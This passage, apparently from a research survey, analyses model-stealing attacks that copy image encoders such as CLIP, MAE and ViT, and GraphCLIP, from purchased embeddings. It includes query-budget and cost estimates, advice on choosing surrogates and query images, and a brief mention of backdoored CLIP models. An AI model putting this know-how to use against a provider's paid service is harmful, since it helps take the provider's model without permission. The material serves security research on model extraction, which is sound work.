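Sha and colleagues got particularly poor results when they used Fashion-MNIST's grayscale images of clothing as queries. When they copied a CIFAR10 classifier from its labels, the copy's agreement with the target was 71.1% using the target's own training images and 18.2% using Fashion-MNIST. Their Cont-Steal attack, which trains on embeddings, is less sensitive to the choice of images, but its agreement with a BYOL encoder still fell from 84.4% to 64.7%.

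They also attacked a public vision transformer (ViT), a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Agreement on CIFAR10 depended on both the images and the attack:

| Surrogate images | Regression | Cont-Steal |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 74.5% | 96.7% |
| STL10 | 55.3% | 94.2% |
| SVHN | 58.7% | 94.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 60.2% | 69.6% |

Sha and colleagues conclude that Cont-Steal performs well regardless of the surrogate dataset's distribution. The last row contradicts this.

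The lack of color offers one explanation. A filter in a network's first layer has separate weights $w_R$, $w_G$ and $w_B$ for the red, green and blue values of a pixel. In a gray picture all three values equal the same number $v$, so the filter computes

$$w_R v + w_G v + w_B v = (w_R + w_G + w_B)\,v$$

Only the sum of the three weights affects the output. During training, all three receive the same gradient and change by the same amount, so the differences between them stay at their random starting values. When the copy later processes a color photograph, those differences affect its embedding.

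Color can't be the whole explanation, because the house-number images are in color but gave only 65.5% agreement with the BYOL encoder. Regression on the ViT also worked slightly better with Fashion-MNIST than with STL10. The collections also differ in size, which changes the number of queries.

### Generating the queries

An attacker with no suitable images can generate them, as Zhang and colleagues do in their DaES attack. In the usual form of this method, developed for classifiers, a generator network turns random numbers into images, and training alternates between two steps. The first updates the surrogate to reduce the distance between its outputs and the target's on the current images. The second updates the generator to increase that distance, so that the next images expose the surrogate's remaining errors.

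The generator step is expensive because the attacker has to estimate how the distance $L$ changes with each pixel. A standard way is to nudge the picture $x$ in random directions and query the target again:

$$\hat g = \frac{p}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{L(x+\epsilon u_j) - L(x)}{\epsilon}\,u_j$$

Here $p$ is the number of pixel values, $\epsilon$ is a small number and the $u_j$ are random directions of length 1. Each estimate takes $m+1$ queries. A color picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so measuring the change along each one takes 3,073 queries, more than the version of RDA that uses the fewest queries needs for the whole attack. A single random direction still takes two queries per picture and gives a very noisy estimate. At 100 pictures per update, the 25,000 queries of standard RDA would allow 125 updates, which is very little training for an image generator.

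The abstract of the DaES paper doesn't give the number of queries, which largely determines whether the attack is practical. MEGEX used 2.5 million queries and its predecessor used 20 million, both with generated images. At Google's 2026 price, those queries would cost $300 and $2,400. DaES may need fewer because embeddings contain more information than class probabilities. But Liu and colleagues found that ImageNet images worked as well as the target's own training images, so paying for that many queries makes sense only when the target's inputs look nothing like public photographs.

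### Copying across architectures

Liu and colleagues used their usual ResNet34 surrogate to copy seven kinds of target, all trained on CIFAR10. The accuracies are again for traffic signs.

| Target's architecture | Weights (millions) | Target | ResNet34 copy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 11.2 | 80.7% | 79.4% | 98% |
| ResNet34 | 21.3 | 76.6% | 76.8% | 100% |
| DenseNet121 | 7.5 | 59.8% | 61.7% | 103% |
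| ShuffleNetV2 | 1.8 | 45.6% | 49.8% | 109% |
| VGG19, batch normalization | 20.0 | 42.7% | 48.5% | 114% |
| MobileNetV2 | 4.0 | 38.8% | 47.3% | 122% |
| VGG19 | 20.0 | 26.9% | 41.7% | 155% |

They conclude that the attack works for different architectures, because every copy comes close to its target or beats it. The copies' accuracies range from 79% to 42% and fall in the same order as the targets', although the surrogate's architecture never changes, so copying a weak encoder produces another weak encoder. An encoder pre-trained on the attacker's 2,500 images, without any queries, reached 71.4% on the same task, and five of the seven copies scored lower. An attacker who wanted to classify traffic signs would have done better without those five attacks, even though they have the highest ratios in the table.

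A surrogate that is too small should lose accuracy. Liu and colleagues report this loss when copying a ResNet34 target into a MobileNetV2, but give no figures. Sha and colleagues give figures for a similar test, in which they used Cont-Steal and the target's own training images to copy ResNet18 encoders into five architectures. The table gives agreement on CIFAR10 for four methods of pre-training the target.

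| Surrogate | SimCLR | MoCo | BYOL | SimSiam | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 83.5% | 85.7% | 84.5% | 85.6% | 84.8% |
| ResNet34 | 83.7% | 85.8% | 85.0% | 85.8% | 85.1% |
| ResNet50 | 84.4% | 86.7% | 85.7% | 86.0% | 85.7% |
| DenseNet161 | 83.1% | 81.3% | 84.5% | 79.1% | 82.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | 81.5% | 79.6% | 83.9% | 81.2% | 81.6% |

Within the ResNet family, a larger surrogate was slightly better for all four targets. Outside that family, size seems to matter less than similarity to the target's architecture. DenseNet161 is much larger than ResNet18, yet on average it did about as badly as the small MobileNetV2. Sha and colleagues suggest that both designs differ more from the target's than a ResNet does. A limited set of embeddings doesn't determine how the surrogate should treat other images, so its architecture influences what it does with them, and two ResNets are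 more likely to treat them the same way.

Wu and colleagues' results are also evidence against a simple explanation based on size. They used a ResNet18 surrogate against five target architectures, and its accuracy relative to the target's varied a lot.

| Target's architecture | Ratio on GTSRB | Ratio on SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 102% | 100% |
| DenseNet121 | 95% | 136% |
| ResNet34 | 87% | 114% |
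| VGG19, batch normalization | 85% | 157% |
| MobileNetV2 | 71% | 213% |

The surrogate's size does not seem to be the main limit. MobileNetV2 has about a third as many weights as ResNet18, so it should have been easy to copy if size were the main limit, but it had the lowest ratio on traffic signs and the highest on house numbers. Only the copy with the matching architecture had almost the same accuracy as its target on both tasks. The other copies seem to have learned noticeably different features.

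An attacker can choose an architecture by testing several. For example, they can set aside 250 of 2,500 purchased embeddings, train a surrogate with each architecture on the rest, and keep the one that best predicts the 250. With regression, StolenEncoder or RDA, this takes no labels or extra queries. Cont-Steal would need new queries for every candidate because it queries the target throughout training. But the 250 images come from the same collection as the others, so a surrogate that predicts their embeddings well may still do badly on unfamiliar kinds of images.

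### Random and public starting weights

Liu et al. initialize the surrogate's weights randomly, so it has to learn everything from the attacker's images, including how to detect edges and colors. Sha et al. and Wu et al. say that they initialize the surrogate but don't say how.

Fine-tuning starts from the weights of a public encoder $g$ and trains all of them to match the target's embeddings, with an extra output layer if the embeddings differ in length. The surrogate can therefore detect edges, colors and many objects before the first query. This would especially help an attacker who has only grayscale images, because the color filters already work. Training can damage these features if the new output layer starts with random weights, because its early errors cause misleading updates throughout the network. A sensible precaution is to train the new layer alone first and the rest afterward.

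A more cautious attacker can freeze the public encoder and learn only a linear map from its embeddings to the target's:

$$f_s(x) = W g(x) + b$$

If $g$ returns 768 numbers and the target returns 1,024, the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ contain 787,456 values, compared with about 21 million weights in a ResNet34. The surrogate has far less capacity to overfit, but it can use only information that $g$ already extracts.

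None of these three groups reports comparing random and public starting weights at the same number of queries, so we can't tell from their results how many queries starting from public weights would save. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of model. Raj and Varma copied image classifiers by training a new final layer on a public encoder, and the copies were much more faithful when the target used that same encoder. Liu and colleagues also cite an attack on language models by Krishna and colleagues, in which both the target and the copy started from BERT, a public text encoder. The attack worked even without knowledge of the target's training data.

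Both cases favor the attacker, because the target and the copy derive from the same public weights. When a provider has trained its encoder from scratch, starting the copy from public weights helps only if separately trained encoders organize images in similar ways.

### How many queries a linear map needs

In the ideal case, the target's embedding is an exact linear function of the public one, $f_t(x) = Wg(x)$. With embeddings of 768 and 1,024 numbers, $W$ has $1{,}024 \times 768 = 786{,}432$ unknown values, and 768 independent queries determine them all, because each reply gives one equation for every row of $W$. To solve the equations, the attacker puts the 768 public embeddings side by side as the columns of a matrix $G$, and the target's replies as the columns of a matrix $T$. Then

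$$T = WG \quad\Rightarrow\quad W = TG^{-1}$$

The inverse exists if no column of $G$ is a linear combination of the others. The attacker can check this before paying for anything, because $g$ is public. Adding the constant $b$ raises the number of queries to 769, which would cost 9 cents at Google's 2026 price.

The attacker can also test the assumption with one more query. If an exact map exists, the $W$ and $b$ computed from the first 769 queries will exactly predict the reply to the 770th.

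For real encoders they won't, because some of the target's embedding is not a linear function of the public one. Let $\sigma^2$ be the mean squared error of the best possible linear map. The attacker has to estimate that map from $n$ queries by least squares, and estimation adds further error. If the public embeddings have $p$ numbers, follow a normal distribution and are independent of the errors, the expected squared error on a new image is about

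$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{p}{n-p-1}\right)$$

Suppose the best map fails to explain 40% of the variance in the target's embeddings. The last column below gives the expected error as a share of the total variance. A surrogate that returned the average embedding for every image would have an error of 100%.

| Queries | Error as a multiple of $\sigma^2$ | Share of variance missed |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 25.8 | 1,031% |
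| 1,000 | 4.3 | 173% |
| 2,500 | 1.4 | 58% |
| 10,000 | 1.1 | 43% |

With just over 768 queries, the fitted linear map predicts the embeddings of new images very poorly, because it reproduces the embeddings it was fitted to almost perfectly, including the parts that no linear map can predict. It needs about 1,280 queries to do better than predicting the average embedding for every image.

Penalizing large weights in $W$ or using fewer inputs avoids the worst of this. To choose the inputs, the attacker can run any number of unlabeled pictures through the public encoder without using any queries, and keep the 100 directions in which its embeddings vary most. With $p = 100$, estimation from 1,000 queries adds only 11% to the error of the best map from those inputs. That map may be worse than the best map from all the inputs, because it can't use the other 668 directions.

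### Linear maps between real encoders

The figure of 40% is realistic. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, 2023) fitted linear maps between many pairs of public image encoders, including several CLIP models. It trained each map on ImageNet pictures with squared error, then measured $R^2$, the share of the variance in one encoder's embeddings that the map predicts from the other's. $R^2$ was above 0.6 for many pairs, and higher when the two encoders had the same architecture or training method. Separately trained encoders therefore have a lot in common, but they don't have the exact linear relation that the count of 768 queries depends on.

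Classification suffers less than these errors suggest. Moayeri and colleagues took a classifier that worked on one encoder's embeddings and gave it mapped embeddings from another encoder. The retained accuracy, which is the resulting accuracy divided by the classifier's usual accuracy, was high for many pairs. Embeddings mapped from some vision transformers trained on labels even gave higher accuracy than usual. Most of the encoders were trained on ImageNet and the test also used ImageNet, so an attacker should expect less favorable results on other images.

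Mapping other encoders to CLIP worked well, but mapping CLIP to other encoders retained much less accuracy. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this mainly to CLIP's shorter embeddings, since it is harder to predict many numbers from fewer. An attacker would therefore do better to start from a public encoder with embeddings at least as long as the target's.

Their experiment on the amount of data suggests a far larger query budget than the counting argument does. When they mapped three encoders to a SimCLR ResNet50, they needed roughly a fifth of ImageNet's training pictures to recover the target's accuracy. That is about 256,000 queries, which would cost about $31 at Google's price. This is not a minimum, however, because they fitted the maps by gradient descent and, in their standard setup, made only six passes over the data. If they kept to six passes with fewer pictures, the smaller runs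 also had fewer weight updates. Solving the least-squares problem directly would avoid this and might take far fewer queries.

Researchers have since used similar maps to explain the decisions of image classifiers. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses one to translate a classifier's features into CLIP's space and compare them with text. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, fit maps in both directions and check their quality with a separate test. Researchers doing this kind of work don't pay for CLIP's embeddings, so they have little reason to look for the smallest number that suffices.

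Moayeri and colleagues mapped other encoders' embeddings into CLIP's space and compared them with CLIP's text embeddings of class names, which allowed those encoders to classify pictures without labeled examples. Self-supervised vision transformers reached 85% accuracy at sorting ImageNet pictures into 17 broad categories. Most encoders were barely better than guessing at reading digits; CLIP did better, but still poorly. Most encoders beat CLIP at naming colors. The map seems to translate the information the public encoder already captures into CLIP's coordinates, without transferring CLIP's other abilities or weaknesses.

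### Crediting the public encoder

This makes the accuracy of a surrogate with public starting weights hard to interpret. The problem is clearest when the encoder is frozen, because a linear probe on the learned map's output is also a linear probe on the public encoder. Before the first query, a probe on $g$ could already do anything that a probe on the surrogate's embeddings can do. By stretching some directions and shrinking others, the map can change how quickly a probe learns or how well it does with few labels, but it can't add information. A paper could report that such a surrogate has 98% of the target's accuracy even though the queries contributed nothing to that accuracy.

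The queries do make the surrogate's embeddings resemble the target's, so a customer can add them to an existing search index or use them with a classifier trained on the target's embeddings. If the target is CLIP, they also work with its text encoder.

Fine-tuning a public encoder can improve the surrogate's accuracy because it changes the features themselves. The no-query baseline is the public encoder's own accuracy. Suppose the target scores 80% on some task and the fine-tuned surrogate scores 79%. If the public encoder scored 76%, the queries added only 3 points, and if it scored 81%, they lowered accuracy by 2 points.

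A fair comparison of starting weights would therefore use the same images, loss and architecture for both surrogates. It would also report results for the public encoder and for an encoder pre-trained on the attacker's own images, both without any training on the target's embeddings. It should measure accuracy, agreement with the target, and the distance between the surrogate's embeddings and the target's. Distance would show the effect of the queries most directly, because a public encoder's embeddings start in a different coordinate system from the target's and often have a different length.

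## Copying masked-image and CLIP encoders

Most of the target encoders so far learned by comparing views of images. MAE learned by filling in hidden patches and CLIP by matching images to captions, so attacks that rely on altered views of an image having similar embeddings may work less well on them. A copy of CLIP's image encoder may also have to work with CLIP's text encoder.

### Agreement with three public encoders

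Sha and colleagues used regression and Cont-Steal to copy public ViT, MAE and CLIP image encoders, then trained a linear CIFAR10 classifier on top of each target and each copy. The table shows how often each target's classifier agreed with its copy's.

| Query images | ViT, Cont-Steal | MAE, regression | MAE, Cont-Steal | CLIP, regression | CLIP, Cont-Steal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 96.7% | 55.5% | 71.2% | 81.5% | 88.9% |
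| STL10 | 94.2% | 45.1% | 62.4% | 55.0% | 90.5% |
| SVHN | 94.4% | 41.9% | 54.8% | 57.8% | 89.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 69.6% | 39.5% | 50.1% | 46.5% | 59.8% |

MAE has the lowest agreement of the three encoders for every set of images and both attacks. The targets had similar CIFAR10 accuracies (89.6% for ViT, 90.0% for MAE and 90.3% for CLIP), so MAE's embeddings contained the information a classifier needs, but the copies failed to reproduce it.

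The paper doesn't report accuracies for these copies, but its agreement figures show that they are worse encoders than MAE and don't just make different mistakes. With CIFAR10 queries, the copy's classifier disagreed with MAE's on 28.8% of the test images. MAE's classifier was wrong on only 10.0%, so on at least 18.8% of the images it was right and the copy was wrong. The copy's accuracy is therefore at most 81.2%. The same calculation for STL10 queries gives at most 72.4%, almost 18 points below MAE's accuracy.

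With images of house numbers as queries, the copies of ViT and CLIP agreed with their targets surprisingly often, far more than the copy of the small BYOL encoder did. Starting from public weights could help explain this, but Sha and colleagues specify neither the starting weights nor the architecture of these copies. If the copies of ViT and CLIP started closer to their targets than the copy of MAE did, part of MAE's disadvantage would be unrelated to its training on masked images.

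### Possible reasons for MAE's low agreement

The most likely cause is the lack of invariance to augmentation, because Cont-Steal gives the two encoders different views of each picture. Suppose all embeddings have length 1, and let $r$ be the average cosine similarity between the target's embeddings of two random views of one picture. Even an exact copy of the target would then have an average similarity of only $r$ on Cont-Steal's positive pairs.

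A surrogate that ignores the alterations can score higher than an exact copy, whose average similarity to the target is $r$. Let $m$ be the average of the target's embeddings over all views of a picture. The average of $\lVert m\rVert^2$ over pictures equals $r$. A surrogate that always returns the direction of $m$ has an average similarity of $\lVert m\rVert$ on that picture, and its average over all pictures can be as high as $\sqrt{r}$. At $r = 0.9$ the difference is small, since the exact copy scores 0.90 and this surrogate scores up to 0.95. At $r = 0.5$ the scores are 0.50 and up to 0.71, so training favors a surrogate that behaves quite differently from the target.

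This may have happened with MAE, but it can't be the full explanation. The regression attack uses unaltered pictures and needs no invariance, yet with CIFAR10 queries it reached only 55.5% agreement with MAE, compared with 74.5% for ViT and 81.5% for CLIP. CLIP also fits this explanation poorly, since Cont-Steal copied it well even though its training used no augmentation except random cropping.

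There is weaker evidence that mismatched views make the copy worse. With STL10 queries, switching from regression to Cont-Steal raised agreement by 39 points for ViT, 36 for CLIP and only 17 for MAE. Sending the same view to both encoders would test this directly without extra queries. An exact copy would then match every positive pair perfectly, however the target encodes altered pictures.

Another possibility is that MAE's embeddings vary mostly in ways that don't matter to the classifier. To reconstruct pixels, the encoder has to keep track of colors, textures and positions. Suppose one direction in the embedding records brightness with a variance of 100, and another separates cats from dogs with a variance of 1. A surrogate that reproduces the first perfectly and ignores the second captures 99% of their combined variance but can't tell cats from dogs. A linear probe on the target can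 still separate them, because it can give the small direction a large weight.

An attacker could check for this with the embeddings they have already bought. They would find the directions in which the embeddings vary, divide the values along each direction by their standard deviation, and train the surrogate on the result, so that low-variance directions count as much as high-variance ones. This also magnifies directions that contain only noise, so it would be sensible to leave out those with the very lowest variance. If agreement rose sharply for MAE and barely at all for CLIP, unequal variance would be a good explanation.

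In one experiment on public models, Sha and colleagues found one MAE model harder to copy than one ViT and one CLIP, but this doesn't yet show that masked-image training protects an encoder. The three encoders differ in training data and probably in size as well as in training method, and Sha and colleagues tested them on a single downstream task. A fairer comparison would train the same transformer twice on the same pictures, once with masking and once with a contrastive loss, and copy both with the same surrogate and starting weights.

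### One embedding or one per patch

A vision transformer produces an output for every patch and, in many versions, an extra output meant to represent the whole image. MAE's loss compares reconstructed patches with the originals, so it doesn't require any single output to summarize the image. A service that sells one embedding per image has to choose what to return, usually the extra output or the average of the patch outputs. Sha and colleagues don't say which they used for MAE, and the choice could affect how easy the target is to copy.

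For a standard picture with 196 patches and 768 numbers per patch, the encoder computes 150,528 numbers, but the customer receives only their average over the patches, which has 768. Suppose a picture has two patches, with outputs $(1,0)$ for sky and $(0,1)$ for grass. A surrogate that swaps the two outputs returns the same average, $(0.5, 0.5)$, so its loss is zero even though both patch outputs are wrong.

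That error doesn't affect the classification of whole pictures, but it badly damages dense prediction, where a model has to label every part of a picture or estimate its depth. Dense prediction is a major use of DINO-family encoders, which Meta trains without labels or captions. An owner who distills such an encoder can train the student to match the patch outputs as well as the summary. A customer who receives only the summary can't, so the surrogate's patch outputs have no direct training target and may not be usable.

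If the service did return every patch output, each query would give the attacker 196 times as many numbers. Regression could then compare the encoders patch by patch:

$$L = \frac{1}{NP}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\lVert f_s(x_i)_p - f_t(x_i)_p\rVert^2$$

Here $P$ is the number of patches. A convolutional surrogate would need some adjustment, because a ResNet normally ends with a 7 by 7 grid of features for an image that a ViT cuts into a 14 by 14 grid of patches.

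The usual score for labeling regions is intersection over union, which is the area where the prediction and the truth overlap, divided by the area covered by at least one of them. If a road covers 100 patches and the model marks 100 patches as road, 80 of them correctly, the score is $80/120$, or 67%. Sha, Liu and Wu and their colleagues all tested their copies on classifying whole pictures, so their results don't show whether any of the copies would do well on this measure. Wu and colleagues also say that versions of RDA designed for larger transformers are largely unexplored.

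### CLIP copies tested with classifiers

Liu and colleagues used StolenEncoder to copy the image encoder of a ResNet50 version of CLIP, using all 113,000 images in STL10. Wu and colleagues used RDA to copy a ResNet50 version too, using 60,000 images from Tiny ImageNet. At RDA's default of ten views per image, that makes 600,000 queries, more than five times as many as StolenEncoder. At Google's 2026 price, the queries would cost about $14 for StolenEncoder and $72 for RDA.

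| Task | CLIP, Liu et al. | StolenEncoder copy | Ratio | CLIP, Wu et al. | RDA copy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.7% | 96.6% | 98% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 96% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.4% | 84.8% | 94% | 89.9% | 87.4% | 97% |
| SVHN | 70.9% | 71.3% | 101% | 69.5% | 57.6% | 83% |
| GTSRB | 80.5% | 74.5% | 93% | 68.6% | 55.8% | 81% |

RDA beat StolenEncoder when Wu and colleagues tested both on a CIFAR10 encoder, but here its ratios are lower than StolenEncoder's on three of the four tasks. The two papers' setups are too different to rank the attacks. Wu and colleagues used a smaller surrogate and a linear probe, and to save time they trained on one view of each image per pass instead of the usual five. The classifier matters a lot, since CLIP itself scored 12 points lower on traffic signs in Wu and colleagues' tests than in Liu and colleagues'.

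Another of Liu and colleagues' results makes StolenEncoder's ratios less impressive than they look. One of the targets in their other experiments was a SimCLR encoder they pre-trained without CLIP on 105,000 STL10 images, nearly the same collection they used to copy CLIP.

| Task | Copy of CLIP | SimCLR encoder trained on STL10 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.6% | 97.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 84.8% | 90.0% |
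| SVHN | 71.3% | 57.0% |
| GTSRB | 74.5% | 75.0% |

The SimCLR encoder did better than the copy of CLIP on three of the four tasks. The comparison isn't exact, because the SimCLR encoder had a smaller architecture and took 32×32-pixel images, while the copy took 224×224-pixel images. Still, someone who already had these images and wanted to read traffic signs or sort clothing would have gained nothing by querying CLIP. Only the result on house numbers suggests that querying CLIP helped a lot.

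The tasks are also poor tests of what makes CLIP valuable. MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN images are at most 32 pixels across, and enlarging them to 224 pixels adds no detail. The attackers' own images were also small, at 96 pixels across for STL10 and 64 for Tiny ImageNet. A surrogate trained on enlarged small images is given no examples of how CLIP encodes fine detail, such as a shop sign in the background, and these tests would not reveal that gap.

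Both papers compare the GPU time used to copy CLIP's image encoder with the time used to train CLIP. StolenEncoder took 53.9 hours on one GPU and RDA took 16.2, while both papers give 255,744 GPU-hours (432 hours on 592 GPUs) for CLIP. But OpenAI's paper reports that training time for the largest ResNet version, which uses about 64 times the computation of the ResNet50 version they copied. Dividing by 64 gives roughly 4,000 GPU-hours for the ResNet50 version. That is still about 74 times as long as StolenEncoder took, though the hardware differed and the CLIP figure includes training a text encoder, which neither attack copied.

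### Why RDA put less weight on contrast

Wu and colleagues reduced the relative weight of RDA's contrastive loss for CLIP because CLIP's embeddings are unevenly spread. They judged the spread from a two-dimensional plot of 200 pictures from each CIFAR10 class, and attributed the unevenness to the captions, which occupy part of the same space and push mismatched pictures away.

Uneven embeddings are a problem for a contrastive loss, which pushes the surrogate's embedding of a picture away from the embeddings of other pictures. These pushes largely cancel if the other embeddings point in all directions, but add up if they are bunched together. The average of many unit vectors with a typical pairwise cosine similarity of $c$ has a length of about $\sqrt{c}$, which is 0 when $c = 0$ and 0.71 when $c = 0.5$. The loss would therefore steadily push even an exact copy of a bunched target outward,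 away from the target's arrangement.

The adjustment makes sense, but Wu and colleagues report no CLIP result with equal weights, so their paper doesn't show how much it helped. An attacker could measure the spacing in seconds by computing the average cosine similarity between the embeddings they have bought for different pictures, rather than judging it from a plot.

The adjustment may still be needed, even though Sha and colleagues' copies of CLIP reached about 90% agreement using only a contrastive loss. They retrained the linear classifier for each copy, and a retrained classifier can compensate for embeddings that are too spread out, which a text encoder can't do because its embeddings are fixed.

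### Image embeddings, text embeddings and scores

*Beyond Native Success* (Xiang, Yang and Jiang, 2026) groups CLIP's applications by which of its outputs they use. The table below adds a last column showing what an attacker has after copying only the image encoder.

| Output | Typical uses | What the copied image encoder provides |
|---|---|---|
| Image embedding | Linear probes, searching images by image | Everything needed |
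| Text embedding | Comparing prompts or search queries | Nothing |
| Image–text score | Zero-shot classification, searching images by text, reranking | Only the image side |

Their own experiments with backdoored CLIP models show how much the choice of output can matter. A backdoor is a hidden behavior set off by a trigger, such as a small patch in the picture. Three of the backdoors worked almost every time in systems that read image embeddings, but the same three models had a success rate of 0.0001 in searches that matched images with text. Backdooring a model is a different attack from copying it, so these figures don't predict how a surrogate would perform, but they are a good reason to test each use separately.

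An attacker who has copied only the image encoder can still build a zero-shot classifier if the service also sells text embeddings. A classifier for 43 traffic signs needs only 43 text embeddings, or a few hundred if the attacker averages several phrasings of each name, and the attacker can buy them once and reuse them. Supporting searches with whatever words a user types is harder, because every new search needs a new text embedding. The attacker must either keep buying embeddings or copy the text encoder too, presumably by regression on the embeddings of many sentences.

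### What a linear probe leaves untested

For zero-shot classification, each class name usually goes into a prompt such as "A photo of a dog", which has the text embedding $t_i$. *ATAC* (2025), a paper on defending CLIP against adversarial images, gives a rule for the predicted class that amounts to

$$\hat y(x) = \arg\max_i \; \cos\big(f(x), t_i\big)$$

CLIP multiplies the similarities by a learned constant before turning them into probabilities, but this doesn't change which class wins.

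The experimenter fits a linear probe's weights to the surrogate, so the probe can correct for a rotation of the whole embedding space and for many subtler errors. For example, if the surrogate adds the same unwanted vector to every embedding, the probe's constant $b$ offsets it. Zero-shot classification uses fixed text embeddings, so the same vector raises some classes' scores and lowers others' for every picture.

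To see how large an error matters, take embeddings of length 1 and compare two classes, $a$ and $b$:

$$f_s\cdot(t_a - t_b) = f_t\cdot(t_a - t_b) + (f_s - f_t)\cdot(t_a - t_b)$$

The left side is the surrogate's score for $a$ minus its score for $b$. It equals the same difference for the target plus an error of magnitude at most $\lVert f_s - f_t\rVert\,\lVert t_a - t_b\rVert$.

Suppose the target's embedding of a cat picture has a cosine similarity of 0.27 with the text embedding for "cat" and 0.24 with the one for "dog", a margin of 0.03. If the surrogate's embedding of the picture has a similarity of 0.95 with the target's, the two are 0.32 apart. If the two text embeddings have a similarity of 0.9, they are 0.45 apart. The surrogate's margin can then differ from the target's by as much as 0.14, nearly five times the margin itself. But if the surrogate's error points in a random direction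 in a space of 1,024 dimensions, it typically changes the margin by only about 0.004, and the surrogate still classifies the picture as a cat.

The average similarity between the two encoders' embeddings therefore doesn't determine whether zero-shot classification still works. A surrogate with an average similarity of 0.95 may be nearly perfect or useless, depending on whether its errors lie along the directions that separate one text from another. Systematic errors are more dangerous, and a contrastive loss that spreads image embeddings too far apart may well cause them. The CLIP experiments above can't show which kind of error a surrogate makes, because they all retrain a classifier on each copy.

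### A zero-shot test on graphs

Xu and colleagues ran the missing test on graphs instead of images. In their regression attack on GraphCLIP, they scaled both encoders' outputs to length 1, so the squared error depends only on direction. They then paired each surrogate with the original text encoder and classified nodes in seven unseen graphs without fitting a new classifier.

The table averages their results over the seven graphs. The surrogates are a smaller version of the target's own architecture (GraphGPS) and two simpler kinds of graph network (GAT and GCN).

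| Encoder | Weights (millions) | Zero-shot accuracy | Agreement with target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 128.0 | 62.4% | – |
| Small GraphGPS | 11.1 | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| GAT | 2.9 | 62.0% | 83.0% |
| GCN | 1.0 | 61.8% | 80.2% |

A network trained by regression, with less than a hundredth of the target's weights, still matched the text encoder well enough to come within one point of the target's accuracy. Even the best of the three surrogates had a gap of 0.4 points, larger than the 0.15-point average that Xu and colleagues give in their abstract. The most faithful surrogate was also the least accurate, so an attacker's choice would depend on whether they wanted to classify nodes or imitate the target.

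The choice of queries mattered much more than in the classifier tests on images. When Xu and colleagues trained the surrogate GCN only on a graph from Reddit, it agreed with the target on 93.3% of nodes in a graph from Instagram, another social network. On Cora, a network of scientific papers, agreement was 36.5%, and the surrogate's accuracy was 34.0% compared with the target's 64.9%. A new classifier fitted to the surrogate's embeddings might have hidden much of this failure by learning where the surrogate had placed papers on each subject.

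They also argue theoretically that regression is enough. Suppose the surrogate's embedding of every queried node is within $\varepsilon$ of the target's, and every new node is within $\varepsilon$ of some queried node under both encoders. By the triangle inequality, the two encoders' embeddings of a new node are then at most $3\varepsilon$ apart. If the text embeddings of the two predicted classes are a distance $\kappa$ apart, the surrogate's score for its own predicted class exceeds its score for the target's predicted class by at most $3\kappa\varepsilon$.

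Xu and colleagues conclude that the predictions will be the same once $3\kappa\varepsilon$ is small enough, but this also requires that the decision not be close. For the earlier cat and dog text embeddings, $\kappa$ is 0.45, so even an error of $\varepsilon = 0.05$ allows a shift of 0.07, more than twice the margin of 0.03.

They say the same attack should work on any model that pairs an image, audio or other encoder with a public text encoder. The theory carries over to CLIP, but the assumption of a public text encoder may not. GraphCLIP used an existing language model as its text encoder and left it unchanged, while OpenAI trained CLIP's two encoders together. A company that kept such a model private would presumably keep both encoders private, so the attacker would have to buy the text embeddings.

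### Training on captions as well

An attacker who has captions can train for zero-shot classification directly. Xu and colleagues note that many works on images combine regression on embeddings with a contrastive loss on image–text pairs:

$$L = \lambda_1 \sum_i \lVert f_s(x_i) - f_t(x_i)\rVert^2 \;-\; \lambda_2\sum_i \log\frac{e^{f_s(x_i)\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{f_s(x_i)\cdot v_j/\tau}}$$

Here $v_i$ is the text encoder's embedding of the caption for picture $i$. The first term trains the surrogate to copy the target, and the second trains it to pick out the right caption. Xu and colleagues left out the second term because captions for graphs are scarce and private. Captioned pictures are easy to find online, so someone copying an image encoder has less reason to leave it out.

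The caption term penalizes errors that change which text a picture matches, which the regression term penalizes too lightly. But if the text encoder is private, each caption requires a query. The captions also teach the surrogate things that didn't come from the target's image encoder, so a high zero-shot score no longer measures copying alone. Training one surrogate with captions and one without, on the same pictures, would separate the effect of the captions from that of copying.

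Moayeri and colleagues fitted linear maps into CLIP's space using only image embeddings, and the mapped embeddings still worked with CLIP's text encoder. This is some evidence that captions aren't essential for images either.

### Testing a copy of CLIP

The corresponding test for an image encoder is to pair the surrogate with the target's text encoder and classify pictures without further training. The accuracy of these predictions and their agreement with the target's predictions measure how much of CLIP's zero-shot ability the surrogate retains. The same test works for SigLIP, Google's variant of CLIP, which is trained to judge separately whether each picture and text match.

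This test also avoids most of the trouble with baselines. An encoder trained independently of CLIP can score very well with a linear probe, as the SimCLR encoder did, but its embeddings have no particular relation to CLIP's text embeddings. Its zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR10 should therefore be around 10%, even if its embeddings happen to have the right length. If a surrogate trained without captions scores 60%, nearly all of the difference must come from the target's embeddings.

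A harder version of the test uses captioned pictures and measures how often the right picture is among the first ten results for its caption. Small errors in the embeddings are more likely to change this ranking than a choice between ten classes, where the margins are wide, because many of the thousands of pictures searched match the caption almost as well as the right one. An attacker should trust this result over any classification score if they want to run a search engine on the copy, or to design images that fool CLIP's zero-shot classifier, which requires the surrogate's gradients to reflect how CLIP's scores change.

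## How closely copies match ImageNet-scale and commercial encoders

Most of the copies described so far imitate small encoders trained on small images, while companies sell larger encoders. Copies of larger encoders have almost matched their targets on some tasks and fallen well short on others.

### An ImageNet encoder and 250,000 queries

Dziedzic and colleagues copied a public ResNet50 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with SimSiam. They queried it with ImageNet images, trained the copies with InfoNCE and fitted linear probes for five tasks. Their largest attack used 250,000 queries, which would cost $30 at Google's 2026 price. The last column shows the copy's error rate divided by the target's.

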